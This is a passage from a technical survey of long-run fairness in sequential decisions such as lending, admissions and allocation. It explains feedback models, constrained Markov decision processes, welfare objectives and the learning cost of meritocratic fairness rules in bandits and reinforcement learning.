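Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, $\tau$ is the admission threshold, and $\alpha$ is the weight the university puts on talent. $K$ depends on how well the test matches what the university wants. The curve is S-shaped. Apart from borderline cases, it has either one stable fixed point or two stable fixed points with a tipping point between them.

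For one set of values that Acharya and colleagues plot, the equation has stable points near 0.00 and 0.98 and a tipping point near 0.61. Groups that start on either side of it develop as follows:

| Generation | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wealth of a group that starts above the tipping point | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| Wealth of a group that starts below it | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.21 | 0.04 | 0.01 |

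Acharya and colleagues searched a grid of parameter values that did not already rule out three fixed points, and found three in about 30% of cases. If the university cares only about talent, there is always a single equilibrium and the gap closes.

Admitting more people either leaves a single equilibrium or raises both stable points and lowers the tipping point. Redesigning the test to match the university's aims also narrows the gap. This can mean making the test depend less on talent, because when the university wants wealthy students and the test measures only talent, the university relies more on information about the applicant's group. A third remedy is a grant that lifts the poorer group past the tipping point. In the example, a group at 0.50 would need a grant of about 0.11, after which it would continue to rise without help.

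### Gaps that begin by chance

*Fixed Points and Stochastic Meritocracies* (Pokharel, Sen and colleagues, 2026) starts with no difference between the groups, whereas the models so far start with some difference in qualifications, responses or reputation. Two groups of equal size compete for college places, and there are enough places for a share $\alpha$ of the population. The college gives priority to "high-type" applicants, and applicants of the same type have the same chance of a place whichever group they belong to. Each person who attends is a high type in the next generation with probability $p$. A high type who misses out remains a high type with a much smaller probability, and a low type who misses out remains a low type.

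On average, the share of high types in each group settles at $\alpha p$, which is 27% if $\alpha = 0.3$ and $p = 0.9$. But chance keeps creating gaps between the groups, especially if the groups are small and places are scarce. With places for 10% of the population and 100 people in each group, the largest gap over 100 generations was typically about 10 percentage points. With ten people in each group, nearly all the high types sometimes belonged to one group.

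These gaps fade, but more slowly when college is more effective. Near the equilibrium just described, the model's equations imply that the expected gap shrinks by about 14% per generation and halves in about five generations. At $p = 0.99$, it shrinks by only 1.4% per generation and takes almost fifty generations to halve.

Pokharel and colleagues then add a small network advantage. Members of whichever group is ahead gain an additional chance $\epsilon$ of being a high type in the next generation if they don't go to college, perhaps because they know more successful people. Solving the equations for the same $\alpha$ and $p$ gives these long-run shares:

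| Network advantage $\epsilon$ | High types, leading group | High types, trailing group |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27% | 27% |
| 0.03 | 35% | 20% |
| 0.15 | 60% | 0% |

At 0.15, the trailing group has lost every college place. The same pattern appeared in a more detailed simulation with continuous ability scores and 500 people in each group. When the leading group's non-students received an average boost of 0.06, compared with an average of 1 from college, that group got about 60% of places. Adding college places weakened the effect but didn't remove it.

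The model makes it hard to recover from bad luck, because a low-type member of the trailing group can rise only through college. Pokharel and colleagues expect the same pattern when such people can also rise in other ways, but their theorems don't cover that case. If they are right, an institution must keep checking for gaps after it reaches parity, because chance will open new ones and networks may preserve them.

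### Choosing a policy for its equilibrium

Most of these models trace the long-run effects of a familiar rule. *Designing Long-term Group Fair Policies in Dynamical Systems* (2024), by Rateike, Valera and Forré, starts from the desired outcome and searches for a policy that achieves it. Jabbari and Wang also target the outcome, by limiting the gap in average scores, which requires investment in the lower-scoring group.

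If the bank keeps its policy $\pi$ fixed, each group's credit scores follow a Markov chain. The chance that a member of group $G$ moves from score $x$ to score $k$ is

$$P^G_\pi(k \mid x) = \sum_{d,y} g(k \mid x,d,y,G)\;\pi(d \mid x,G)\;\ell(y \mid x,G),$$

where $\ell$ gives the chance of repayment and $g$ describes how the score changes after decision $d$ and outcome $y$. A **stationary distribution** $\mu^G$ is a distribution of scores that one more round leaves unchanged, so $\mu^G = \mu^G P^G_\pi$. The opening example is a chain with two states, qualified and unqualified, and its stationary distribution puts a share $a/(a+b)$ in the first.

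A standard theorem guarantees that the chain converges to a unique stationary distribution from any starting point if people can eventually move from any score to any other and their returns to a score do not follow a fixed cycle.

Rateike and colleagues therefore look for the policy that maximises profit in the stationary distribution, subject to these conditions and a limit on unfairness in that distribution. In their main example, the groups' true positive rates may differ by at most 0.01. Users could choose a different criterion or require a minimum profit instead.

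The method requires transition probabilities that stay constant over time and are either known or estimated from past records. The bank can then calculate a policy's effects at every future step before using it, and never has to update the policy. A policy calculated for one bank's customers also leads to the same equilibrium at another bank if repayment and score changes work the same way there.

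Rateike and colleagues tested the method on FICO data with four score categories, comparing it with classifiers retrained at every step. The long-run policy became as fair as the classifier trained for equality of opportunity and earned only slightly less than the one trained for profit alone. The equal-opportunity classifier had reached equality by lending to everyone. In the simulation, however, a default left the borrower's score unchanged, which removed the main way fair lending did harm in the earlier models.

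In another experiment, the researchers hid the true transition probabilities. They generated temporal records from COMPAS data on 5,278 people and measured profit and unfairness at equilibrium, again with a limit of 0.01 on unfairness.

| Knowledge of the dynamics | Profit | Unfairness |
|---|---|---|
| True values | 0.0489 | 0.009 |
| Estimates from past records | 0.0486 | 0.070 |
| Estimates from new data only, starting with a guess | 0.0425 | 0.080 |
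| Estimates from past records, updated for ten rounds | 0.0486 | 0.010 |

Using estimates from past records reduced profit very little but produced seven times the permitted unfairness. Updating the estimates with ten rounds of new data largely fixed this, but would take decades if each round lasted several years, as it may for long loans.

The choice between one-time grants and lasting reforms also depends on the model. If the stationary distribution is unique, a one-time grant can help people sooner, but its effect on the group's scores eventually disappears. Only a change to the policy, the repayment chances or how scores respond can alter the equilibrium. In the wealth model of Acharya and colleagues, by contrast, a single grant can lift a group permanently.

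The difference arises because a group's average wealth affects each member's prospects in that model. The Markov chain leaves out this effect, as well as the imitation and networks in the other models. Where these influences matter, the transition probabilities change as the group changes, so the theorem no longer guarantees that a fixed policy leads to the equilibrium the bank has chosen.

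## How can a fairness requirement be written into a Markov decision process?

A policy that leads to a fair equilibrium can still treat one group badly for many years on the way there. To cover those years too, researchers usually turn the MDP into a **constrained MDP**, in which the policy must maximise expected reward while keeping other expected totals within limits. Eitan Altman set out the theory in *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (1999). With discounting, the problem is

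$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^t c_i(s_t,a_t)\Big] \le d_i \quad \text{for each } i.$$

Each $c_i$ counts something other than the reward, such as defaults, and $d_i$ is the largest total the decision-maker allows.

The **occupancy measure** $\Lambda^\pi(s,a)$ is the discounted share of time that policy $\pi$ spends in state $s$ taking action $a$. Every total in the problem is a weighted sum of these shares:

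$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\Big] = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s,a} \Lambda^\pi(s,a)\,c(s,a).$$

The limits are therefore linear in $\Lambda^\pi$, which makes them easy to handle. Some fairness requirements fit this form, but several natural ones do not.

### Equal rates in every round

The most direct approach repeats a static criterion in every round. Deng, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with Stepwise Fairness Constraints*, write demographic parity as

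$$\Pr(D_t = 1 \mid G = A) = \Pr(D_t = 1 \mid G = B) \quad \text{for every } t = 1, \dots, H.$$

Equality of opportunity adds the condition $Y_t = 1$ on both sides. The bank can still plan ahead by picking the policy with the highest total reward among those that meet the fairness requirement in every round, whereas the equal-opportunity agent of D'Amour and colleagues considered only the current loan.

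Requiring demographic parity at every step protects people when they apply, but it can prevent a group from catching up. Suppose a college could raise group B's qualifications to the level of group A's by admitting 60% of B and 50% of A for five years. The requirement forbids this plan because the admission rates differ in each of those years. The college has to keep the rates equal, and the gap in qualifications remains.

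There may also be no policy that meets the constraints. Deng and colleagues rule this out by assuming, among other things, that any state can follow any other with at least some minimum probability, whatever the decision. The town bank violates this assumption because its defaulters never return. Deng and colleagues also do not address the long-run well-being of groups. They attribute that problem to a mismatch between the institution's reward and the group's well-being, and write that no existing work can solve it.

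### Equal total benefit

Wen and colleagues address this mismatch by giving the MDP two separate scores. The reward $r$ measures what the bank gains, and a second function, $b$, measures what the applicant gains. In their loan example, $b$ is 1 for an offer and 0 for a refusal. Their version of demographic parity requires

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t b(s_t,a_t) \,\Big|\, G = A\Big] = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t b(s_t,a_t) \,\Big|\, G = B\Big],$$

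or allows a small difference $\epsilon$. If nobody changes groups, this fits the constrained MDP. Let $g_A$ and $g_B$ be the groups' shares of the population, and let $c$ equal $b/g_A$ for members of A and $-b/g_B$ for members of B. The expected total of $c$ is then the gap between the groups, and the bank keeps it between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$.

The requirement now allows the college's five-year plan, provided the totals balance in the end. But the bank must account for the effects of its own decisions. In a loan simulation with a limit of 0.10 on the gap, Wen and colleagues found a gap of 0.42 under a policy that ignored race. A policy that would have met the limit if decisions never changed anyone's score had a gap of 0.14.

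An ordinary MDP always has an optimal policy that doesn't randomize, but a policy may have to randomize to give two groups equal total benefits. Suppose members of group A receive a benefit of ½ whatever the bank does, while members of group B receive 1 under one action and 0 under the other. The groups are equal only if the bank chooses each action for B with probability ½. If B's members received 0 under both actions, no policy could make the groups equal. Wen and colleagues prove that a fair policy always exists when the benefit depends only on the decision, because the bank can offer everyone a loan with the same probability.

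That guarantee depends on a crude measure of benefit that counts every loan as 1, so the bank can balance the totals by making loans to group B that will end in default. The bank could instead count a repaid loan as 1 and a default as −3, but then the benefit depends on the borrower's chance of repaying and the guarantee no longer applies.

Two groups can also have equal totals even if one waits years longer for loans. Suppose $\gamma = 0.9$ and each member of group A receives a loan in each of the first five years, while group B's members receive none. Giving each member of B about eleven yearly loans, starting in year six, would make the totals equal. Those loans would do little for someone in B who needed to start a business in year two. The equality-of-opportunity version has a related flaw because it compares only people who were qualified at the start, which leaves out someone who becomes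 qualified in year three.

### Equal returns

Chi, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Return Parity in Markov Decision Processes*, describe each group by its own MDP. The two MDPs share their states, actions and discount factor but may differ in starting points, transitions and rewards. Return parity requires

$$|V_A - V_B| \le \epsilon,$$

where $V_G$ is the expected discounted reward from group $G$. The decision-maker maximises a weighted average of $V_A$ and $V_B$, so the same reward serves as both the objective and the measure of fairness.

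This makes sense for a film recommendation service whose reward is user satisfaction, but much less sense for a bank whose reward is profit. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the town's high scorers were worth 5 each to the bank and its low scorers at most 3.125. If group A consisted of high scorers and group B of low scorers, the bank could reach exact parity only by earning less from A, for instance by permanently refusing 37.5% of A's residents, which would not benefit anyone in B.

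In some Markov decision processes, no policy can close the gap in reward between groups. Chi and colleagues give an example in which one group starts in a state that yields a reward in every round, the other starts in a state that yields none, and no action leads from either state to the other.

To find out where a gap comes from, they prove an upper bound with three parts:

$$|V_A - V_B| \le \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\big(\delta_r + R\,\delta_\pi + \delta_\mu\big).$$

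Here $\delta_r$ is the largest difference between the groups' rewards in the same situation, $\delta_\pi$ measures how differently the policies treat the two groups, and $\delta_\mu$ is the distance between the groups' distributions over states. $R$ is the largest possible reward.

Suppose the film service uses one policy for everybody and $\gamma = 0.9$. Group A's users spend 80% of their discounted time in a "well served" state, and group B's spend 50%. Satisfaction in that state is 1 for A's users and 0.9 for B's, and it is 0 for both groups in all other states. The actual gap is $(0.8 - 0.45)/0.1 = 3.5$. The bound is 4, with 1 from the difference in rewards, 0 from the difference in policies and 3 from the difference in states.

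When the groups have the same rewards and the same policy, only the part of the bound for states remains, so Chi and colleagues train policies that make the two groups visit each state equally often. In the example, a gap of 0.8 would remain if B's users rose to 80%, because B's users enjoy the same films slightly less than A's users do. The service could also match the groups' state distributions by keeping A's users out of the well-served state.

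### Equal ratios of benefit to need

The gap between groups in one year is usually a difference between two rates, and adding up the yearly gaps can hide a large inequality. In an extreme example from *Adapting Static Fairness to Sequential Decision-Making*, a bank has one blue and 100 red applicants on the first day, and 100 blue and one red on the second. It refuses everyone on the first day and accepts everyone on the second. The gap is zero on both days, but over the two days the bank accepts 99% of blue applicants and 1% of red ones.

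D'Amour and colleagues found this effect in their true positive rates, and it also distorts the bank's incentives. If the bank moves its one red approval to the first day, it still accepts one red applicant in 101, but the daily gaps become 1 and 100 percentage points. A bank that minimises the sum of daily gaps will therefore save its red approvals for days when few red people apply.

The proposed remedy is to add up first and divide afterwards. Each round brings a group some benefit $S_G$, such as loans to qualified applicants, and some need $N_G$, such as the number of qualified applicants. (The paper calls these "supply" and "demand".) The long-term benefit rate is

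$$\frac{\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[\sum_t \gamma^t S_G(s_t,a_t)\big]}{\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[\sum_t \gamma^t N_G(s_t,a_t)\big]},$$

and the difference between the groups' rates must stay below a limit. With other choices of $S_G$ and $N_G$, the same formula covers demographic parity and equal chances of discovery in policing.

A ratio of totals is not itself a total, so this requirement does not fit the standard constrained MDP, as the paper points out. The bank can still require exact equality by fixing a common benefit rate $q$ and requiring the expected total of $S_G - qN_G$ to be zero for each group. For any fixed $q$ these are ordinary constraints, and the bank can try different values.

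A more serious weakness is that the bank's decisions affect the need as well as the benefit. Suppose 100 members of group B are qualified each year and the bank accepts 70 of them. Ignoring discounting, the benefit rate over two years is 140/200, or 70%. Suppose instead that reckless lending in the first year drives so many people into default that only 20 are qualified in the second, and the bank accepts 14. The rate is 84/120, which is still 70%, even though the group has lost 56 good loans.

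### Equal qualifications or equal gains

A requirement on the qualifications themselves would detect this loss. The simplest version requires the same share of qualified people in each group, either at equilibrium or in every round. An institution can satisfy it by lowering the share in the better-off group, as in the model of Mouzannar and colleagues.

Selective labels also make this requirement hard to check. Valdrighi and colleagues let the bank predict the missing outcomes and show how prediction errors distort the gap:

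$$\text{estimated gap} = \text{true gap} + (f_A e_A - f_B e_B),$$

where $f_G$ is the share of the group that the bank refuses and $e_G$ is the average amount by which it overestimates their chance of being qualified. In the first January example, the bank refused 35% of group A and 60% of group B, and the true gap was 40 percentage points. If the bank overestimates refused applicants by 10 points in both groups, it will see a gap of 37.5. Equal errors do not cancel when the refusal rates differ. To guarantee that the true gap stays within $\omega$, it is enough to keep both the estimated gap and the distortion within $\omega/2$.

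*Equal Improvability* (2022) requires that the same share of refused people in each group could be accepted next time with a limited amount of effort. Suppose a bank's cut-off score is 700, and a refused applicant can raise their score by up to 50 points in a year. If half of those refused in group A score at least 650 but only a quarter of those refused in group B do, the bank fails the requirement, even if it accepts the two groups at equal rates.

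Lear and Zhang compare groups by their "qualification gain", which measures how far a person moves between two states. The gains from successive steps must add up to the gain from start to finish. Parity requires the expected total gain to be equal in both groups. Lear and Zhang divide any gap into three parts using two hypothetical policies. The first refuses everybody. Under the second, people move between states as they would under the real policy, but each round's gain is the one they would have had after a refusal.

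In an invented example, anyone with a score of at least 600 gains 10 points a year without a loan, and anyone below 600 gains nothing. A loan adds 50 points. Group A starts at 600 and group B at 560, and the bank lends to everyone in each of the next two years.

| Part of the two-year gain | Group A | Group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without any loans | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Delayed effect of the loans | 0 | 10 | −10 |
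| Direct effect of the loans | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Total | 120 | 110 | 10 |

The direct effect is equal because everyone gets two loans. The delayed effect favours B, because the first loan lifts its members above 600, where scores rise on their own. The rest of the gap comes from circumstances outside the bank's control. The bank could also have produced a 10-point gap by lending less to B, and a regulator would presumably judge the two cases differently.

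When Lear and Zhang trained lending policies to reduce the total gap, the direct part changed more than the delayed part. They also connect the direct part to "benefit fairness", which requires that people who would gain equally from a loan have equal chances of getting one, whatever their group. If applicants in both groups have the same distribution of possible gains, benefit fairness makes the direct part zero. Otherwise, benefit fairness can conflict with reducing the direct part. For example, a bank that lends to everyone satisfies benefit fairness, but the direct part remains if one group gains more from each loan.

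Equal gains also preserve an initial gap. In the example, if both groups gained 115 points, group B would still be 40 points behind. Lear and Zhang correct for this by adding an imaginary earlier period in which both groups have the same qualifications. The initial difference then counts as a gain that one group has already made, and the policy has to offset it.

### Fairness that depends on the past

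All of these constraints apply to a policy's average behavior. But people who judge an actual sequence of decisions often consider who has already had a turn. *Remembering to Be Fair* compares two ways of giving 40,000 vaccine doses each to two countries. In the first, country A receives 20,000 a month for two months, and then country B does. In the second, each receives 10,000 a month for four months. Both plans deliver the same totals, but after two months under the first, A has all its doses and B has none.

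The paper separates three choices: how to score each person's treatment so far, how to combine the scores, and when to check them, for instance after every million doses. Whether the treatment counts as fair depends on the history, which the current state of an MDP may not contain.

Suppose a teacher gives one doughnut a day to either Alice or Bob, and the state is the same every morning because the children eat the doughnuts right away. A policy that depends only on this state must use the same probabilities every day. Flipping a fair coin gives both children the same expected total, but the chance of an exact tie after 24 days is only 16%. If the state also records how many more doughnuts Alice has had than Bob, the teacher can always choose the child who is behind, and the difference never exceeds one. With this difference included in the state, the problem is an ordinary MDP again.

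The allocation algorithm of COVAX, the international programme for sharing COVID-19 vaccines, used such a memory. Its inputs included the number of doses that countries had already received from the programme, according to *Remembering to Be Fair*.

The memory can become very large, however. Kumar and Yeoh (2025), in *Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons*, point out that a running total keeps growing, so a learning program keeps meeting states it has never seen. They propose that the program gradually forget. If $u_t$ is the benefit a person receives in round $t$, the memory becomes

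$$Z_t = \gamma_p Z_{t-1} + u_t,$$

which never exceeds $u_{\max}/(1-\gamma_p)$. Suppose benefits lie between 0 and 1 and we record totals in steps of 0.1. After 100 rounds, a full record for two people has about a million possible values, and the number keeps rising. With $\gamma_p = 0.9$ it stays at about 10,000. The number of values still grows exponentially with the number of people, which forgetting does nothing to prevent. In their experiments, a learning agent found fair policies with the discounted memory but failed with the full record as the horizon grew.

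Forgetting also changes what counts as fair. Kumar and Yeoh imagine Alice alone for ten rounds, receiving one unit in each, before Bob joins. An institution with a full record gives Bob everything for the next ten rounds, although nobody had deprived him of anything. With $\gamma_p = 0.9$, Bob catches up after five rounds. But if Bob had been there from the start and the institution had wrongly refused him, forgetting would halve his compensation. Kumar and Yeoh note that full recall matters most in areas such as healthcare and education funding, where past disparities need correcting.

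### Fair to groups, unfair to individuals

Another objection to the lottery that equalised total benefits is that two people with identical records can receive different decisions. Fairness to individuals usually means treating similar people alike, and fairness to groups does not guarantee this.

Individual fairness does not guarantee group fairness either. The profit-maximising bank in the town of 800 and 100 residents treats people with the same chance of repaying identically, but it accepts 80% of group A and 20% of group B. In *Fairness-Aware Reinforcement Learning (FAReL)*, Cimpean, Orzan and colleagues (2025) trained policies for hiring and for detecting credit card fraud, and also found that neither kind of fairness necessarily implied the other.

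One framework keeps a history of decisions and calculates each fairness measure over a chosen stretch of it. It treats reward and the fairness measures as separate objectives and gives decision-makers a range of policies to choose from. This avoids fixing a limit $\epsilon$ before anyone knows how much it will reduce the reward, though individual fairness still requires someone to decide which people count as similar. Individual fairness can also apply to actions, for example by requiring that a learner not favour an action over another with a higher long-run reward.

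### A constraint or a welfare objective?

A parity constraint limits the difference between groups and ignores how well either of them does. The alternative is to give the MDP a different objective. A **welfare function** $W$ combines the groups' expected benefits into one number, and the policy maximises

$$W\big(V_A^{\pi}, V_B^{\pi}\big),$$

where $V_G^\pi$ now stands for the benefit to group $G$, as distinct from the bank's profit. *Remembering to Be Fair* lists three common choices. Utilitarian welfare is the sum of the benefits, Rawlsian welfare is the smallest of them, and Nash welfare is their product. Suppose a decision-maker has three policies available:

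| Policy | Benefit to A | Benefit to B | Sum | Smallest | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serve mainly A | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Serve both | 5 | 4 | 9 | 4 | 20 |
| Equalise | 3 | 3 | 6 | 3 | 9 |

Exact parity allows only the last policy, although both groups would be better off under the second policy. The Rawlsian and Nash functions are both highest for the second policy.

Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2023), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, argue that such waste is typical. They show that when a policy is chosen to meet common fairness criteria, some other available policy is usually better on every goal the decision-maker cares about. In their college admissions example, the criteria produce a class that is less diverse and less well prepared than one the college could have admitted by pursuing diversity and preparation directly. Similarly, the town bank helped group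 B more and gave up less profit when it aimed at the group's scores.

Cousins and colleagues (2024), in *On Welfare-Centric Fair Reinforcement Learning*, apply the welfare approach to MDPs. They find that the best policy can be random and can depend on the starting state. A decision-maker who replaces the fairness constraint with a welfare objective may therefore still need to randomize, and may also have to remember the starting state.

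One reply from defenders of constraints is that the choice of welfare function can matter as much as the choice of constraint. The utilitarian sum selects the policy that gives group B nothing. It also depends on the units, since tripling all of B's numbers would make it select a policy that serves both groups. Tripling them would not change the ranking by product. Ranking by the smallest benefit, like ranking by the sum, makes sense only if a unit means the same thing to both groups.

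A welfare objective also assumes that the decision-maker wants to maximise other people's welfare, whereas a bank wants profit. A constraint lets a regulator limit how the bank pursues profit without taking over its business. An outsider can check whether a gap exceeds five percentage points more easily than whether the bank has maximised a product of expected benefits. Cimpean and colleagues add that welfare functions suit only problems with a single objective, the division of resources. Hiring can have two objectives, building a strong team and treating applicants equally.

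Setting a minimum for group B instead of limiting the gap resolves part of the dispute. Requiring B's benefit to be at least 4 selects the second policy in the table. This is an ordinary limit in a constrained MDP, and the decision-maker cannot meet it by making group A worse off. But it also allows a policy that gives A 50 and B 4. Whether that is acceptable depends on what is being shared. If the groups later compete for the same houses or college places, a large gain for A can harm B even when B's own benefit stays the same, which is a reason to limit the gap itself.

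| Requirement | Quantity equalised | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Parity in every round | Acceptance rates or true positive rates in each round | Can forbid the temporary differences a group needs to catch up |
| Equal total benefit | Expected discounted benefit to individuals | Hides long delays, and may count harmful loans as benefits |
| Return parity | Expected discounted reward from each group | Equalises the bank's profit if the reward is profit |
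| Equal long-term benefit rate | Total benefit divided by total need | Misses harm that reduces both benefit and need |
| Equal qualifications | Share of qualified people | Can be met by making the better-off group worse off |
| Equal qualification gains | Expected improvement over the process | Preserves the initial gap unless corrected |
| Fairness with memory | Benefits received so far, in full or discounted | A full record grows without limit, and a discounted one forgets past wrongs |
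| Minimum benefit | Nothing, but each group is guaranteed a certain level | Allows any gap above the minimum |
| Welfare objective | Nothing directly | Depends on the welfare function and often on comparable units |

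## What does it cost to forbid favouring a worse action while learning?

*Fairness in Reinforcement Learning* (Jabbari, Joseph and colleagues, 2016) studies a rule that a learner may not choose one action more often than another unless the first has a higher long-run value. This rule does not lower the reward of the best policy, whereas a group constraint such as demographic parity can. But the rule applies from the first decision, when the learner does not yet know which action is better, and this can make learning extremely slow.

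### The rule

The **action-value function** $Q^*(s,a)$ is the expected discounted reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally ever after:

$$Q^*(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a').$$

For the town bank with $\gamma = 0.9$, lending to a low scorer is worth 3.125. Refusing earns nothing this year and leaves the bank with the same applicant next year, so it is worth $0.9 \times 3.125 \approx 2.81$. Lending is the better action, although it loses 0.25 in the first year. A rule based on immediate rewards would forbid the bank to favour lending, which is why Jabbari and colleagues compare long-run values.

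Let $\mathcal{L}(s,a,h)$ be the probability that the learner takes action $a$ in state $s$ after the history $h$ of earlier states, actions and rewards. The learner is fair if, with probability at least $1-\delta$ over histories, the following holds in every round, in every state and for every pair of actions:

$$Q^*(s,a) \ge Q^*(s,a') \;\Rightarrow\; \mathcal{L}(s,a,h) \ge \mathcal{L}(s,a',h).$$

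Two actions of equal value must therefore be chosen with equal probability. If a firm can recruit from population A or population B, and both would serve it equally well in the long run, it has to recruit from each half the time. But the rule never requires the firm to favour the better population, so, as Jabbari and colleagues point out, it could recruit only from A whenever A is better and toss a coin whenever B is better.

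A policy that picks evenly among the highest-value actions is both optimal and fair. Wen and colleagues observe that finding the best fair policy is therefore trivial once the dynamics are known. It is harder when the dynamics are unknown, because the learner must obey a rule about values it doesn't yet know.

### The same rule with a single state

The rule comes from work on bandit problems, in which a learner repeatedly chooses among $k$ options, called arms, each with an unknown average reward. A bandit problem is in effect an MDP with one state. In *Fairness in Learning*, Joseph, Kearns and colleagues (2016) required that a learner never favour an arm with a lower average reward. They adopted the name "meritocratic fairness" in *Fair Algorithms for Infinite and Contextual Bandits* (2016).

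Their algorithm keeps a confidence interval for each arm's average and plays two arms with equal probability as long as their intervals overlap. Suppose the intervals are 0.70 to 0.80 for the first arm, 0.62 to 0.72 for the second and 0.55 to 0.65 for the third. The first arm is clearly better than the third. But the first and second might be equal, and so might the second and third, so the algorithm has to play all three with equal probability. Once a gap opens in such a chain of overlapping intervals, the algorithm permanently drops the arms below the gap.

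In the hardest cases, neighbouring average rewards differ by about $1/(3k)$. Telling two of them apart takes on the order of $k^2$ observations of each arm, so a learner that plays all $k$ arms evenly needs about $k^3$ rounds. A learner without the fairness constraint starts to do well after about $k$ rounds. With ten arms, that is 1,000 rounds compared with 10, ignoring constants. Joseph and colleagues prove that no fair algorithm can improve on $k^3$.

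Forbidding a learner to favour a worse action affects its reward differently when it also sees information about each option, such as a loan application. The loss can be small if the expected reward is a linear function of that information. *Attack-Resistant Uniform Fairness for Linear and Smooth Contextual Bandits* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) measures this loss by regret, the total reward a learner loses compared with always choosing the best option. In the paper's linear model, the constraint raises the best achievable regret over $T$ rounds from the order of $\log T$ to $\log^2 T$, an additional factor of about 14 at a million rounds.

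Other relationships are much harder to learn fairly. Joseph and colleagues show that a fair learner can need a number of rounds exponential in the number of features if an applicant repays only when they meet every condition on an unknown list, such as having a degree and no earlier default.

### The chain

Forbidding a learner to favour a worse action can make its learning time exponential in the number of states, even in a very simple environment. Jabbari and colleagues prove this with a chain of $n$ states and two actions. "Right" moves the learner one state along the chain, or keeps it in place if it is already in the last state, and "left" sends it back to the start. Every state gives a reward of 0.5 except the last, which gives either 0.5 or 1.

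The learner may know all of this except the reward in the last state. If that reward is 0.5, all actions are equally good everywhere and the rule requires a fair coin toss in every round. If it is 1, right is the better action. The learner can't tell these two cases apart until it reaches the last state, so until then it has to toss the coin, apart from the small failure probability $\delta$.

A chain of 20 states takes 19 moves to the right in a row. The chance that any one attempt succeeds is

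$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{19} = \frac{1}{524{,}288}.$$

Most attempts fail within a move or two, and the average wait for the first success is $2^{20} - 2 = 1{,}048{,}574$ rounds, or almost 2,900 years at one decision a day. A learner free of the rule would choose right 19 times in a row and see the result. During the wait, the fair learner earns 0.5 a round when it might be earning 1.

Each additional state doubles the time needed. If there are $k$ actions and only one leads onward, the time grows like $k^n$. Ordinary learning algorithms need only polynomially many rounds in the number of states.

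This is a worst case, and it depends on how severe the setbacks are. If "left" moved the learner back one state instead of to the start, a learner choosing by coin toss would reach the end of the 20-state chain in 380 rounds on average. A firm that keeps most of its experience with a new group of recruits after an interruption is closer to this milder chain. The theorem shows that no fair algorithm is fast in every MDP, but not that fair learning is slow in a typical one.

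### Two ways to relax the rule

Jabbari and colleagues consider two weaker rules, each with a tolerance $\alpha$. **Approximate-choice fairness** allows a small preference for a worse action:

$$Q^*(s,a) \ge Q^*(s,a') \;\Rightarrow\; \mathcal{L}(s,a,h) \ge \mathcal{L}(s,a',h) - \alpha.$$

**Approximate-action fairness** allows any preference, however strong, between actions of similar value:

$$Q^*(s,a) > Q^*(s,a') + \alpha \;\Rightarrow\; \mathcal{L}(s,a,h) \ge \mathcal{L}(s,a',h).$$

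Approximate choice helps very little. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the learner can go right with probability 0.55 instead of 0.50, which shortens the average wait in the 20-state chain to about 190,000 rounds. The wait still grows exponentially with the length of the chain.

Approximate-action fairness avoids this growth. When the last state gives a reward of 0.5, the two actions are equally good, and the relaxed rule lets the learner move right every time. When the reward is 1, moving right is better. A learner that knew the reward was one of these two values could therefore go straight to the last state.

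A learner that knows less must first make sure that it is not favouring a much worse action. The algorithm of Jabbari and colleagues, Fair-E³, does this in four steps:

1. In an unfamiliar state, it acts at random for as many rounds as discounting leaves significant. Random choice is always fair.
2. After enough of these random trials from a state, it can estimate the state's reward, its transitions and the long-run value of each action. The state then counts as known.
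3. In known states, it discards every action whose estimated value is too far below the best. Whatever it does with the remaining actions is fair within the tolerance, and the optimal policy is still available.
4. It uses the remaining actions to make two plans, one for reaching unfamiliar states and one for earning reward in known ones. It follows the first if that plan is likely enough to succeed soon, and the second otherwise.

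Exploration ends because each state needs only a limited number of trials. The proven number of rounds grows with the fifth power of the number of states, but it also contains the factor $k^{1/(1-\gamma)}$, where $k$ is the number of actions. This factor arises because random trials have to cover the possible sequences of actions over the whole period that matters. With two actions, it is 1,024 at $\gamma = 0.9$, about a million at $\gamma = 0.95$ and about $10^{30}$ at $\gamma = 0.99$. Jabbari and colleagues prove that no algorithm can avoid this kind of growth under approximate-action fairness, although learners without a fairness rule can avoid it.

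| Rule | What the learner may not do | Rounds needed in the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Exact fairness | Choose an action more often than another that is at least as good | At least on the order of $k^n$ |
| Approximate choice | Choose it more often by over $\alpha$ | At least on the order of $\big(k/(1+k\alpha)\big)^n$ |
| Approximate action | Choose an action more often than another that is better by over $\alpha$ | Polynomial in $n$, exponential in $1/(1-\gamma)$ |

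The patient bank invested in low scorers because its discount factor was high, so the rule slows learning most for the kind of decision-maker that long-run fairness seems to need. The bound for Fair-E³ is also of little use for small problems. At $\gamma = 0.9$ with 20 states and two actions, the factors for states, actions and discounting alone multiply to about $10^{23}$, far more than the million rounds of coin tossing. Jabbari and colleagues did not try to make the bound tight.

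The relaxation also weakens the protection. A firm that finds populations A and B equally good may recruit only from A forever, even if B is slightly better. But it must learn enough about B to know that the difference is small, which Jabbari and colleagues consider an improvement on firms that never find out.

### Should the learner be fair while it is still learning?

Applying the rule only after the learner has finished could avoid most of this cost. Jabbari and colleagues object that the learner's decisions in the meantime may badly harm the people they affect, especially if learning is long or never stops. Exempting even a small fraction of decisions from the rule could permit discrimination against a correspondingly small population.

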